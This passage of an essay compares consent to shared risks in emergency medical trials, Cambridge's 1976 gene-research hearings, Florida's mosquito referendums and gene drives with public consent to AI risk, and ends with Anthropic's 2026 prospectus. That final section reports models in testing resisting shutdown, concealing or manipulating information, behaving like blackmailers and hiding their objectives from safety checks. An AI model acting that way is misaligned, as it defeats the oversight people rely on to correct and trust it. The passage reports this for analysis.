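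Mark Cichon, one of the trial's investigators, added that a patient's mental state might make consent impossible in hospital too. He told American Medical News (2004) that informed consent is "not simply asking for permission" but a discussion. Many patients may be unable to consent in hospital for this reason, but the rule requires both that the patient can't consent and that existing treatment is unsatisfactory.

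The dispute was about the meaning of "unsatisfactory". Kipnis and his co-authors accepted that blood has risks and that nobody knew whether PolyHeme was better. They considered the evidence about organ failure weak, since badly injured people need more blood and are more likely to die anyway, and they remarked that the number of bandages on a patient might also predict death. They thought this uncertainty was a good reason for a trial with consent. They seem to have the better argument, because almost every treatment has some drawback, so the condition would exclude very little on Northfield's reading. The final death rates don't settle the dispute, since a successful trial could still have enrolled people wrongly.

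American Medical News reported in December 2004 that review boards at 16 institutions had approved the trial and two had not. By March 2006, four of the 31 hospitals then listed had suspended recruitment.

It was also unclear how much communities could have learned about the risks. Northfield had stopped an earlier PolyHeme trial in surgical patients and had not published the full results. According to the Associated Press's *Study using fake blood attacked*, ten patients given PolyHeme in that trial had heart attacks, while patients given real blood had none. Northfield's chief executive, Steven Gould, said that PolyHeme had not caused the heart attacks and that the company had hidden nothing. According to Medical Device Daily, he also said that three publications had reported on the study. Even so, residents at a public meeting could weigh only the risks that the organisers described, and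 the company that knew most about those risks wanted the trial to go ahead.

### How many people heard about the trials

Publicity for these trials seems to reach very few of the people enrolled in them. Bioethics Today's *The Wonders of Polyheme...By Press Release* describes a telephone study of more than 10,000 residents around Albany, New York, where one hospital was testing PolyHeme, and reports that essentially none of them knew anything about the trial. In Agres's *Controversial blood trial continues*, Glenn McGee, a bioethicist in Albany, says that twice as many people were aware of the trial there as in any other surveyed region. Both accounts come from critics of the trial, and neither gives a percentage.

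Researchers later asked patients or their families whether they had heard of the trial before being enrolled. *Variation of community consultation and public disclosure* covers a trial of treatments for prolonged seizures in children at 15 sites. The organisers publicised the trial through meetings, mailings, news releases and public service announcements. Of the 304 participants enrolled without consent, 12 had heard of it beforehand.

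Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, interviewed 93 patients and relatives after a trial that gave plasma, the liquid part of blood, to injured people in air ambulances. None recalled hearing about the trial through its publicity, and none had known that they could opt out. The median interview took place three and a half years after enrolment, and nearly half of those interviewed didn't remember that they or their relative had been in the trial. Some may therefore have heard the publicity and forgotten it, though a forgotten notice would also be of little use for opting out.

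Social media lets researchers reach far more people. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* (Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter et al., 2024) reports that advertisements for one trauma trial reached 11.8 million people around 52 sites. The trial's websites had 144,197 views, or about one for every 80 people reached, and 17,206 people completed a survey. It isn't clear how many of the others took in what they saw. People have little reason to stop scrolling for a study that will concern them only if they have a serious accident nearby.

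### How many people approved

People who answer surveys about these trials mostly approve of them, though approval depends on the question. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected the responses of 42,448 people to surveys about 27 trials. Approval was 86.5% for holding a trial in the respondent's community, 73.0% for enrolling the respondent, 68.6% for enrolling a relative, and 58.4% for research without consent in principle.

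Different people answered different questions, and the wording varied between trials, so these figures don't prove that anyone held inconsistent views. But Longfield, Morris and colleagues (2008), in *Community meetings for emergency research community consultation*, asked both kinds of question in a survey of 150 people who attended public meetings about PolyHeme in San Antonio, Texas. They found that 82% approved of the local study and 35% objected to research without prior consent. Since those figures total 117%, at least 17% apparently did both. These people may have thought this trial was worth an exception, or been more willing to let it happen than to be in it. Fewer than two-thirds of those surveyed wanted to take part or enrol their family, with or without consent.

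The people who answered the surveys also differed from the people in the trials. Feldman and colleagues report that at American sites, 29.3% of enrolled patients were African American, compared with 16.7% of survey respondents. Men were 65.6% of all patients but 42.9% of survey respondents. Groups with more African American or male respondents tended to be less favourable, so the surveys probably overstated support among the people most likely to be enrolled. The FDA has never said what level of approval a trial needs, and a board may approve a trial whatever the surveys show.

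Most people who have been in a trial seem content afterwards. In the plasma survey, 88.2% agreed with their own or their relative's enrolment without consent. But their answers depended partly on how the trial turned out. After the interviewer told them that plasma had reduced deaths, agreement rose to 94.6%. When she asked them to imagine that it had not helped, agreement fell to 79.6%. A result that nobody knew until later can't determine whether researchers were entitled to enrol someone in 2015. The interviews were also mainly with survivors and their families, and only nine were about patients who had died.

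### Silence from people who could have opted out

An opt-out lets people who object to a trial exclude themselves, but it may not be an adequate substitute for consent. In the seizure trial 158 people joined the opt-out list, and in a trial of treatments for cardiac arrest 50 people asked for bracelets reading "NO STUDY". *Why persons choose to opt out of an exception from informed consent* (2013) reports the views of 46 of them. Most (70%) thought emergency research was important, but 87% objected to any research without consent.

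These people had clearly refused, but it is much harder to know what everyone else's silence meant. In the plasma survey, 8.6% said they would have opted out if they had known how. If that was typical of the 169 patients enrolled without consent at the Pittsburgh site, about 15 of them were in the trial only because they hadn't heard about the bracelets. Counting everyone without a bracelet as willing would have wrongly included them.

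The bracelets still had some value because they let the few people who wore them refuse to take part. A trial that offers a way to refuse is better than one that doesn't, but silence can't count as consent unless people know they are being asked.

### The conditions applied to AI

The emergency rule governs medical research and does not bind AI companies, but one can still reasonably ask how many of its conditions a company could meet if it offered its warnings about extinction in place of consent.

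The company's best argument is that many of the people exposed to the risk of AI may themselves benefit, which is one of the rule's tests. New medicines could save people who would otherwise die, and faster economic growth could lift others out of poverty. If Bostrom is right that AI could cure ageing, everyone alive is in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatment is unsatisfactory. On this view, the public is better placed than the civilians who Kipnis and his colleagues suspected were taking a risk for the sake of soldiers.

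This argument partly meets the first two conditions. A woman with an untreatable cancer has an urgent need, and she might well volunteer for a dangerous experiment. But a medical trial would enrol only her, whereas the experiment with AI also includes her healthy neighbours. The rule also requires earlier research to support the hoped-for benefit, and PolyHeme had already been through two phases of human trials. Companies can point to what their present systems do for patients, but this is weaker evidence about the more powerful systems that people fear. And if safer, more limited systems could produce many of the same medicines, critics could object that an alternative was available, as the ethicists did about blood in the hospital. The company would then have to show that waiting for those medicines was worse than taking the risk.

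The condition that consent be unfeasible is much harder for a company to meet. It is separate from the condition that the work could not practicably go ahead without a waiver, which a company might say it meets because it can't collect consent from eight billion people. The rule also requires that the people exposed be unable to answer, and most of the public can answer. Researchers cannot know in advance who will be in a car crash, but everyone is exposed to extinction risk, so a company would know whom to ask. Parents can answer for small children.

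A company might reply that competition leaves no time to seek consent. In an emergency trial, researchers have to establish from scientific evidence how soon a patient needs treatment. The pressure on AI companies comes largely from each other, and they could relieve some of it by agreeing to slow down. Even a real lack of time would excuse them only while it lasted. Perhaps nobody could have asked the public a sensible question in 2015, when Altman wrote his first warning and few people understood what he was describing. That excuse was much weaker by 2026, just as the case for doing without consent was weaker in the hospital than in the ambulance.

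The AI warnings probably do better than the trials in one part of public disclosure, because extinction is news everywhere and concerns everyone, so far more people will remember the warning than remembered a leaflet about a plasma trial. But the rule requires disclosure of a particular plan, with its risks and expected benefits, before the work starts. A general statement that AI might kill everyone doesn't describe what a company intends to build next year. Consultation also requires somebody to collect the public's views and give them to a body that can still refuse. Companies have published warnings without this consultation.

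The conditions about monitoring and results depend on people surviving to learn from early harm. PolyHeme's monitoring committee could review the first patients' deaths and recommend a halt to protect later patients. Extinction would leave nobody to protect or to read the final report. A committee for AI would have to act on earlier signs, such as a model deceiving its testers, and people would disagree about what those signs meant. This makes independent monitoring harder, but also more important, because nobody could correct a mistake after extinction.

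Northfield wanted its trial to proceed, and its share price moved with news of the trial. But the company could not decide for itself whether the rule's conditions were met; it needed permission from the FDA and from each hospital's review board, and some boards refused. An AI company's leaders also stand to gain from going ahead, but they decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable, unless a government stops them.

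A refusal also kept people out of the PolyHeme trial. If a review board rejected the trial, that hospital's patients got saline and blood as usual, and a resident of a city where it went ahead could still opt out by wearing a bracelet. Someone who objects to the risk from AI cannot opt out in a comparable way if a company elsewhere goes ahead, and neither can a country that bans AI development at home.

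## Gene research in Cambridge and modified mosquitoes in Florida: votes on a shared risk

People can sometimes join together to refuse a danger that none of them could escape alone. Two American communities had that chance when scientists proposed to work with genetically modified organisms near their homes. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of Harvard's gene research, had a panel of residents study it, and then allowed it with conditions. In the Florida Keys in 2016, the people nearest a planned release of modified mosquitoes voted against it on the same day the surrounding county voted in favour.

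### The hearings in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, for example by putting an animal's gene into a bacterium. Scientists were the first to warn of its dangers. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until they better understood the hazards. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on how to resume the experiments.

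Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at P3, the third of four levels of physical containment. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that a local weekly, the Boston Phoenix, put the plan on its cover in June 1976 under a headline about biohazards. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) released its safety guidelines for the research on the same day.

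According to the transcript of MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told the scientists at the hearing to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He also asked whether scientists ever had accidents or showed poor judgement. Cambridge Day reports that when people asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered in probabilities, which didn't reassure the audience.

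After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. Vellucci had hoped for a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. The council later extended the pause, by three months according to one Harvard Crimson article or by four according to another, *Red Tape and DNA*.

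The scientists had already paused some of their own work before the city became involved. One Cambridge resident told Cambridge Day that the pause was noble but that people took it as an admission of guilt. AI companies, by contrast, have warned the public and continued their work.

### Nine residents and seventy-five hours of testimony

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He explained his choice of members in a memo of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists, and it would be hard to find any who knew the subject but had no settled view.

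Sullivan named nine residents instead. The list in Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* includes a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a businessman who had been mayor. Two members were doctors, but according to Cambridge Day, none of the nine had experience in biological research.

The board could hire scientific consultants, ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory designs, and take questions from residents. Sullivan gave it two months, but it took about four, meeting twice a week and hearing arguments from both sides much as a jury would. According to the Harvard Crimson, the members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. They then unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than the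 federal ones.

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work, according to the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. The praise from the losing side is the better evidence that the process was fair.

A Hoover Institution article about a later citizens' panel objects that non-experts on such panels depend too heavily on their own prejudices and on whichever materials and advocates the organisers choose. This is a weakness, but the Cambridge board could request evidence itself and did not have to rely on a prepared briefing.

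Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that public deliberation about new technology is usually limited to the risks scientists know best. The Cambridge board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Some people objected that moving genes between species broke God's law, but the board's remit did not cover that objection. A public discussion of AI that covered only the probability of extinction could leave out people who object to the technology for other reasons.

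### The ordinance of 1977

The council passed its ordinance nine to none on 7 February 1977. Vellucci had said the previous August that he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety before he would support the research. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he fought for a ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance that allowed the work.

The text of the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) is short and quite specific. Anyone doing the research had to:

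- follow the NIH guidelines, write a safety manual and train laboratory staff;
- use, for P3 experiments, organisms bred to be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory;
- check whether organisms had escaped into the bodies of laboratory workers, as far as the technology allowed;
- report any unusual illness among those workers to the city's health commissioner;
- include a technician and an outside community representative on the institution's safety committee.

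The ordinance banned experiments more hazardous than the approved P3 work. It also set up a city committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have afforded, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

The permission covered only research, and the council treated it that way. When Biogen announced a manufacturing plant in 1980, its lawyer assumed that the city had already settled the matter by allowing research under strict guidelines. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (1980), the council decided that manufacturing was a separate question and called the review board back. The council extended the rules to private companies the following year. Anyone who claimed that the public had accepted advanced AI by accepting chatbots would be making the same assumption as Biogen's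 lawyer.

The city's power to refuse did not drive the industry away. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, describe the ordinance as the most restrictive in the country and try to explain why it still helped anchor biotechnology firms in Cambridge. About 130 companies now hold permits there, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from the research anywhere. That safety record is reassuring about gene research, but the council could not have foreseen it in 1977, and its decision would have been just as legitimate if something had later gone wrong despite the precautions.

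### Two votes in the Florida Keys

The mosquito *Aedes aegypti* spreads dengue, Zika and yellow fever, and insecticides control it poorly. The British company Oxitec proposed to release modified males in the Florida Keys. Males do not bite. The modified males would mate with wild females and pass on a gene that killed the offspring, so the population would shrink.

Key West's city commission objected to the plan in 2012. On 5 August 2016 the FDA found that a trial was unlikely to harm people or the environment, but its decision covered only Key Haven, a small community about a mile east of Key West, according to Science News' *FDA OKs first GM mosquito trial in U.S. but hurdles remain*. Because many residents opposed the trial, the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District put it to two votes on 8 November 2016, one in Key Haven and one across all of Monroe County.

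The Key Haven ballot question asked whether voters favoured "an effectiveness trial in Key Haven using genetically modified mosquitoes" to suppress a disease-carrying species, according to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016). The county question was similar. Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* reports that Key Haven voted against the trial by 419 to 224 (65% to 35%), while the county voted for it by 23,218 to 16,912 (58% to 42%).

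Neither vote was binding. The district's five elected commissioners made the decision, though most had promised beforehand to respect the result, according to the Cayman Compass. The two results conflicted, which made that promise hard to keep. The chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that he thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, and that he expected the board to go ahead at another site. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports that the board soon approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two.

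The trial did not start for more than four years. Responsibility moved from the FDA to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Oxitec applied again with a different mosquito. The EPA (2020) granted an experimental permit on 1 May 2020. The permit ran for two years, and the agency could cancel it at any time, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. On 18 August, after about two hours of heated testimony, the district's board approved the trial by four votes to one. At the time, a dengue outbreak had infected 47 people in the county. Oxitec began the releases in spring 2021 on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key, and none took place in Key Haven.

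### Whose vote should have counted?

Key Haven's residents had a good claim to decide because the company would have released the insects around their homes. *Aedes aegypti* seldom flies far, so most of any risk would have stayed in the neighbourhood. The county also had a claim, since everyone in it faced the diseases the trial might help prevent. Key Haven voted against the trial and the county voted for it, so the result depended on whether the vote was limited to the people at risk or included everyone who might benefit.

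The result also depended on the voting rule. If the county had required a two-thirds majority, as many bodies do for serious decisions, its 58% vote in favor would have counted as a refusal.

The board's compromise in effect let Key Haven veto the site but not the trial. That seems fair to Key Haven, but it's less clear what the people of Cudjoe Key or Vaca Key had agreed to. When they voted in 2016, the FDA's decision covered a release only in Key Haven, so a Vaca Key resident who voted yes could have been agreeing only to a release there. Goodman's reply, that only two precincts in the county had voted against, was reasonable. But the insects had also changed, and nobody held a second referendum. In the original version all the offspring were meant to die, while in the later one only the daughters died and the sons could pass the gene on for several generations.

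The commissioners who approved the new trial in 2020 were elected officials acting within their powers, so residents had the same sort of representation as people in Cambridge had through their council. But an official who also relied on the 2016 vote would have been stretching it to cover a new mosquito in a new place four years later.

### A veto for everyone

Both communities let some people impose a decision on others who disagreed. In medicine, a patient's refusal is enough to prevent an operation, because it would be done on that patient's body. Several writers have tried to apply this idea to engineering projects, land use and business. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that it doesn't work in those areas, and Häggström relies on his argument when he discusses AI.

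Informed consent includes the right to refuse. If everyone affected by a project has that right, a single refusal stops the project. Hansson thinks an arrangement that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" should not be called informed consent.

The first option is demanding. If each of Key Haven's 643 voters had decided independently and been 99% likely to agree to the trial, the chance that all of them would agree was 0.99 to the power 643, or about one in 640. If all but one in a million of the world's eight billion people supported a project, 8,000 people would still oppose it.

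Another problem with a veto is that refusal can also cause harm. If one resident had stopped the mosquito trial, the neighbours would have been left with any dengue it might have prevented, and they hadn't agreed to that either. Defenders of a veto can answer that catching a disease from a wild insect is different from being exposed to an insect that a company released on purpose. Many people share that intuition, but it gets weaker when the disease is common and the release is very safe.

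Hansson also objected that nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, which was the difficulty in the Keys. He thought, too, that consent directs attention to whether people accept a finished proposal, when they ought to help shape it and develop alternatives. Key Haven's voters could answer only yes or no to Oxitec's plan, while the Cambridge board could propose new conditions, and the research that the council approved was safer than what Harvard had first proposed.

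Jukka Varelius argued in a 2009 paper (abstract on PhilArchive) that consent with a veto can still have some uses in collective decisions. It would suit a climbing party deciding whether to cross a glacier in bad weather, for instance, because the group is small, everyone can be asked, and staying put is usually acceptable. None of these conditions holds for a risk to the whole world.

Hansson is right that a majority vote does not mean that the people who lost consented. The 16,912 people who voted against the trial in Monroe County did not agree to it. When collective consent binds dissenters, it is because they had an equal say in a fair procedure and can try to reverse the result. This justification is weaker than a patient's signed consent and depends much more on how well the procedure worked.

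### Consent to changing the climate

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, raises the same problem for the whole planet. If a government sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, no one could live outside the altered climate. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines three ways people might still consent.

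Wong thinks explicit consent, the kind a patient gives, would be impossible in practice to get from everyone affected by geoengineering, and strictly impossible to get from people who do not yet exist. He also doubts that such consent could be valid when even scientists are deeply uncertain and some of the people asked could not opt out.

Implied consent is agreement inferred from what people have accepted in similar situations. An AI company might argue that because people tolerate nuclear power stations or drive cars, they would tolerate a comparable risk from AI. Wong objects that this requires an objective way to compare risks whose probabilities nobody knows. This inference also assumes that people apply the same values in politics as in the market, and that those values stay the same over time. It also leaves the decision to the experts who compare the risks, because if they can work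 out what people have implicitly accepted, they have no need to ask them.

The remaining kind is hypothetical consent. Wong mentions Dworkin's objection to it and adds that people will probably not all accept the same conditions for the hypothetical agreement, because geoengineering could change what a good human life looks like and reasonable people disagree about what a good life is. This difficulty seems at least as great for AI. A monk, a programmer and a patient with a fatal disease could agree about the odds of extinction and still disagree about whether the future AI might bring was worth having.

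Wong argues that people's preferred model of consent depends on the kind of democracy they favour, and he does not conclude that consent is useless. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will tend to demand explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may think it enough that people have reason to accept the institutions that decide. He warns critics of geoengineering against calling it undemocratic merely because individuals can't vote on it directly.

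An AI company might welcome that warning, since it allows the public to consent through representatives, but those representatives would have to actually make the decision. The climate researchers David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, whom Wong discusses, would accept a decision about geoengineering from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. A company's board of directors doesn't meet that description, even if its members sincerely worry about the public.

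Häggström also gives up individual consent but still requires democratic consent. He would require companies to obtain it even if he were sure that AI posed no danger of extinction, because successful AI would upset every part of the labour market and transform society. This is a strong demand, since the public did not vote on the steam engine or the internet. It is easier to defend if the companies are right about how large and fast the change will be.

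### A village's agreement to a gene drive

Researchers who want to fight malaria with modified mosquitoes have had to decide whose agreement they need. Some hope to use a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an insect's offspring inherit instead of the usual half, so a small release could spread the change through a wild population.

In July 2019 the research consortium Target Malaria released genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes, without a gene drive, in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso. After years of meetings there, it had asked the village as a whole to agree to the release. It also asked individuals for consent when its staff needed to collect mosquitoes in their homes. Opponents such as the campaign organisation ETC Group disputed whether people had been properly informed and consulted. The bioethicists Pamela Kolopack and James Lavery had argued in 2017 that living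 near a release does not by itself make a person a research subject whose individual consent is necessary. Their approach would prevent a single villager from vetoing a release, but it does not settle how a village should decide.

One answer is to let the community use its own procedure. Wong quotes a proposal by the philosopher Kyle Whyte that researchers whose work would affect Indigenous peoples should seek consent early and through those peoples' own customary laws. This respects the community but can leave the decision to elders or chiefs whom some residents would not have chosen. An outsider who insists on a secret ballot might protect those residents while overriding the customs of everyone else.

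Sterile males die within weeks and leave no descendants, so Bana's agreement covered most of the people the insects could affect. A successful gene drive, however, might spread into Mali or Ghana, where people had never heard of the meetings in Bana. A village that refused to host the first release could still find the modified mosquitoes in its houses a few years later. One village's agreement to release a gene drive is therefore worth having but isn't enough.

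### How notice became agreement in Cambridge

Readers of the Boston Phoenix in June 1976 had notice of the laboratory but had not consented to it. By the following February, their elected council had agreed to it on their behalf. This change depended first on timing. If the newspaper had published its story after Harvard had built the laboratory and finished the experiments, the council could have held an inquiry, but it would have been too late to consent. The moratorium kept Harvard from going ahead with the experiments while the board worked, so the council could still decide whether to allow them.

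The council also had the power to refuse. It forbade the most hazardous experiments, and Harvard had to take seriously the possibility that it would forbid the rest. Without that power, the hearings would have resembled the public meetings that researchers must hold before an emergency medical trial, where residents can speak but cannot decide whether the trial goes ahead.

The board needed evidence from sources outside Harvard's control. Its members heard scientists who opposed the work, and they could demand plans and reports. The Keys did less to provide such evidence. A campaign for the trial sent mailers to voters, according to WLRN (2016), and the chairman of the deciding body thought that the voters who rejected the trial had been misinformed. He may have been right, but both sides would have had more reason to trust the result if a panel like Cambridge's had first examined the claims.

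Finally, the city had borders and a list of voters, though the danger extended beyond them. A microbe that escaped from Harvard could have crossed the river to Boston, where no one had voted for the Cambridge council. A defender of AI companies could fairly argue that if nine councillors could approve research that many people feared might start an epidemic, it may seem inconsistent to say that Congress could not approve AI.

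But Cambridge only added local restrictions to national ones, and never claimed to approve the research for Boston. Work in Cambridge needed the city's agreement, but that agreement wasn't enough for everyone the work might affect. A Bostonian who objected still had a complaint. It was fairly small only because the precautions were strict and the remaining risk seemed low, and neither is true of an AI project whose own leaders fear that it could kill everyone.

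### An electorate for a worldwide risk

Americans make up about 4% of humanity. In a US election, even one fought largely over AI, they could reasonably accept a risk for themselves, but they would also be accepting it for everyone else. Key Haven's residents voted against the mosquito trial, and it was not held near their homes. A woman in Jakarta could neither vote in the US election nor avoid the risk.

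Häggström does not settle how to combine results across countries from the elections he calls for. If every country had to agree, about 200 governments would each hold a veto, and the problem Hansson described would return, though fewer people could cause it. If a majority of countries were enough, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count for as much as India. If a majority of the world's adults were enough, India and China would have more than a third of the votes. Many governments do not answer to voters, so their agreement would not show what their citizens thought.

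A world referendum would avoid some of this. It would need honest vote counting in dictatorships and an explanation of the risk that people could understand in hundreds of languages, and neither is likely soon. These obstacles are practical, so it is still worth asking what a successful referendum would achieve.

A majority vote could probably bind adults who voted against a small risk. Majorities approve roads and power stations that will predictably kill some people, and few of us think that every dissenter has been wronged. It is much harder to believe that 51% of voters could bind the other 49% to a one-in-four chance of death. Morrow and his colleagues say a legitimate decision must respect people's moral rights, which plausibly include a right not to be killed for other people's benefit. Cambridge could also amend its ordinance and the EPA could cancel Oxitec's permit, but nobody could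 reverse a decision that had led to extinction. It is uncertain where the limit lies between a small risk and a one-in-four chance of death, and it presumably depends on how much the dissenters stood to gain.

Children make up nearly a third of the world's population and would have no vote. Their parents could vote for them, as parents consent to a child's medical treatment. But a father may agree to a dangerous operation on his daughter only if she needs it, not to cure his own heart disease. An elderly man is entitled to vote for faster AI in the hope of living longer. If he also casts a vote for his granddaughter, he should consider only her interests, which may well favour waiting. A referendum in which adults voted mainly for their own benefit could therefore leave children with the same complaint they had before.

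People not yet born can't vote, even through representatives. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, describes the debate over their consent to inherited genetic changes as philosophically confused, and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict those changes. If he is right, the missing consent of future people is no objection to AI development either, though a company could not claim their presumed consent in its defence. Present voters' obligations to later generations would need another basis, such as a duty not to destroy what those generations would otherwise inherit. Governments already act on a similar duty when they bury nuclear waste at sites meant to stay safe for thousands of years.

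These gaps matter more for accepting the risk than for refusing it. Cambridge could forbid a dangerous experiment without Boston's permission, and a country can forbid one on its own territory without the world's. Refusing can still harm outsiders. A man in Lagos with an incurable cancer might die because American voters had delayed a treatment that AI would have found. He would have reason to be angry, but he would struggle to show that the voters owed him a cure that meant risking everyone else's life.

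## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and the lawsuit that quotes it

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. The company was asking investors to accept a risk, though nobody has asked the world's voters to accept the risk from AI. A prospectus describes a company's business and its dangers to possible buyers, and Anthropic's mentioned risks to the whole of humanity.

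On 12 November four non-profit groups quoted an amended version of the filing in a lawsuit against Anthropic and four other developers. Statements that help protect a company from lawsuits by its shareholders can also help other people sue it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX, which went public in June, had 38 pages of them. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Reading Anthropic's section would take nearly five hours at an ordinary speed.

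Much of the prospectus's discussion of risk concerns familiar business problems, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or depending on a few large customers. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the best-known sentence in full. Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization", as well as outside researchers, regulators and others, had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

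In that sentence Anthropic reports other people's concerns without adopting them, and it gives no probability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Amodei was much blunter when he gave a 25% chance of things going really badly.

Anthropic also told investors that its own safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are "incomplete", and that people have already got around them. The condition about safeguards might reassure a reader only if it were met, and Anthropic did not claim to have met it.

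Some of the prospectus's statements about Anthropic's models describe things that have already happened. In testing, the models made "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information" and showed "behavior resembling blackmail", according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Tests like these show what a model can do in situations researchers set up, which may be quite unlike ordinary use, but they are still firmer evidence than a forecast.

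Anthropic also said that its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company concluded its ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline as a result". The models now write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing part of its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could damage the work meant to detect it.

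According to another passage, losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Insurance is one of the usual ways a dangerous business makes sure it can pay the people it injures. Without enough insurance, those people depend on the company's assets. If the assets fall short, shareholders don't have to make up the difference, because they can lose only what they paid for their shares.

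If an AI system caused $3 trillion of damage and its developer and insurers could together pay only $300 billion, the victims would bear the other 90%. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1986 that a business in this position has too little reason to be careful, because it will never have to pay in full for the worst harm it might do.

### What securities law gives a buyer

In 1933, after the crash of 1929 had ruined many investors, Congress passed the main American law on selling new shares. The law requires companies to tell buyers the relevant facts. A company files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's staff can demand fuller or clearer disclosure, but the law doesn't ask them to judge whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the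 SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares and that anyone who claims otherwise commits a crime.

The company must disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its likely size. A 2% chance of a factory fire might be material to a company with one factory but not to one with a hundred. The SEC's rules also require a section on the investment's main risks.

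A buyer who has read all this can decline or insist on a lower price. If she thinks the shares are worth $83 provided the company survives, and sees a 20% chance that it won't, she should pay no more than about $66.

She can also sue for damages under section 11 of the 1933 Act if the registration statement contained a material untruth or left out a material fact that it needed to include. She can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but the others can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

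The 1933 Act treats knowledge and agreement differently from the law of accidents. A buyer cannot recover damages for a particular false statement if the company proves that she already knew the truth about it. But her agreement to go without the facts is no defence, because the Act voids any term in which a buyer gives up in advance the right to sue.

### The share sale and Senator Warren's objection

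The warnings did not deter many buyers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, set out a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day, Anthropic (2026) increased the number to 980 million and set the price at $83. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

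Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The banks then used an option to buy more shares, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought non-voting shares privately. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put the total at about $119.5 billion before fees. A small part of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

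Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had written to Amodei on 27 October. She asked for answers by 3 November, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026). Her questions included whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models, how the new money would affect the risks, and how much of its growth came from customers with no financial ties to it. According to Direct Message News, she also called for a closer look at the dangers before the stock market became linked to them.

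On 18 November Warren wrote that Anthropic had failed to answer for possible threats to people's retirements and the financial system. She called on the SEC to protect investors and on Congress to quickly put safeguards on AI development. Other critics of the industry were by then also warning of systemic financial risk (Common Dreams, *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*, 2026), but the sale went ahead.

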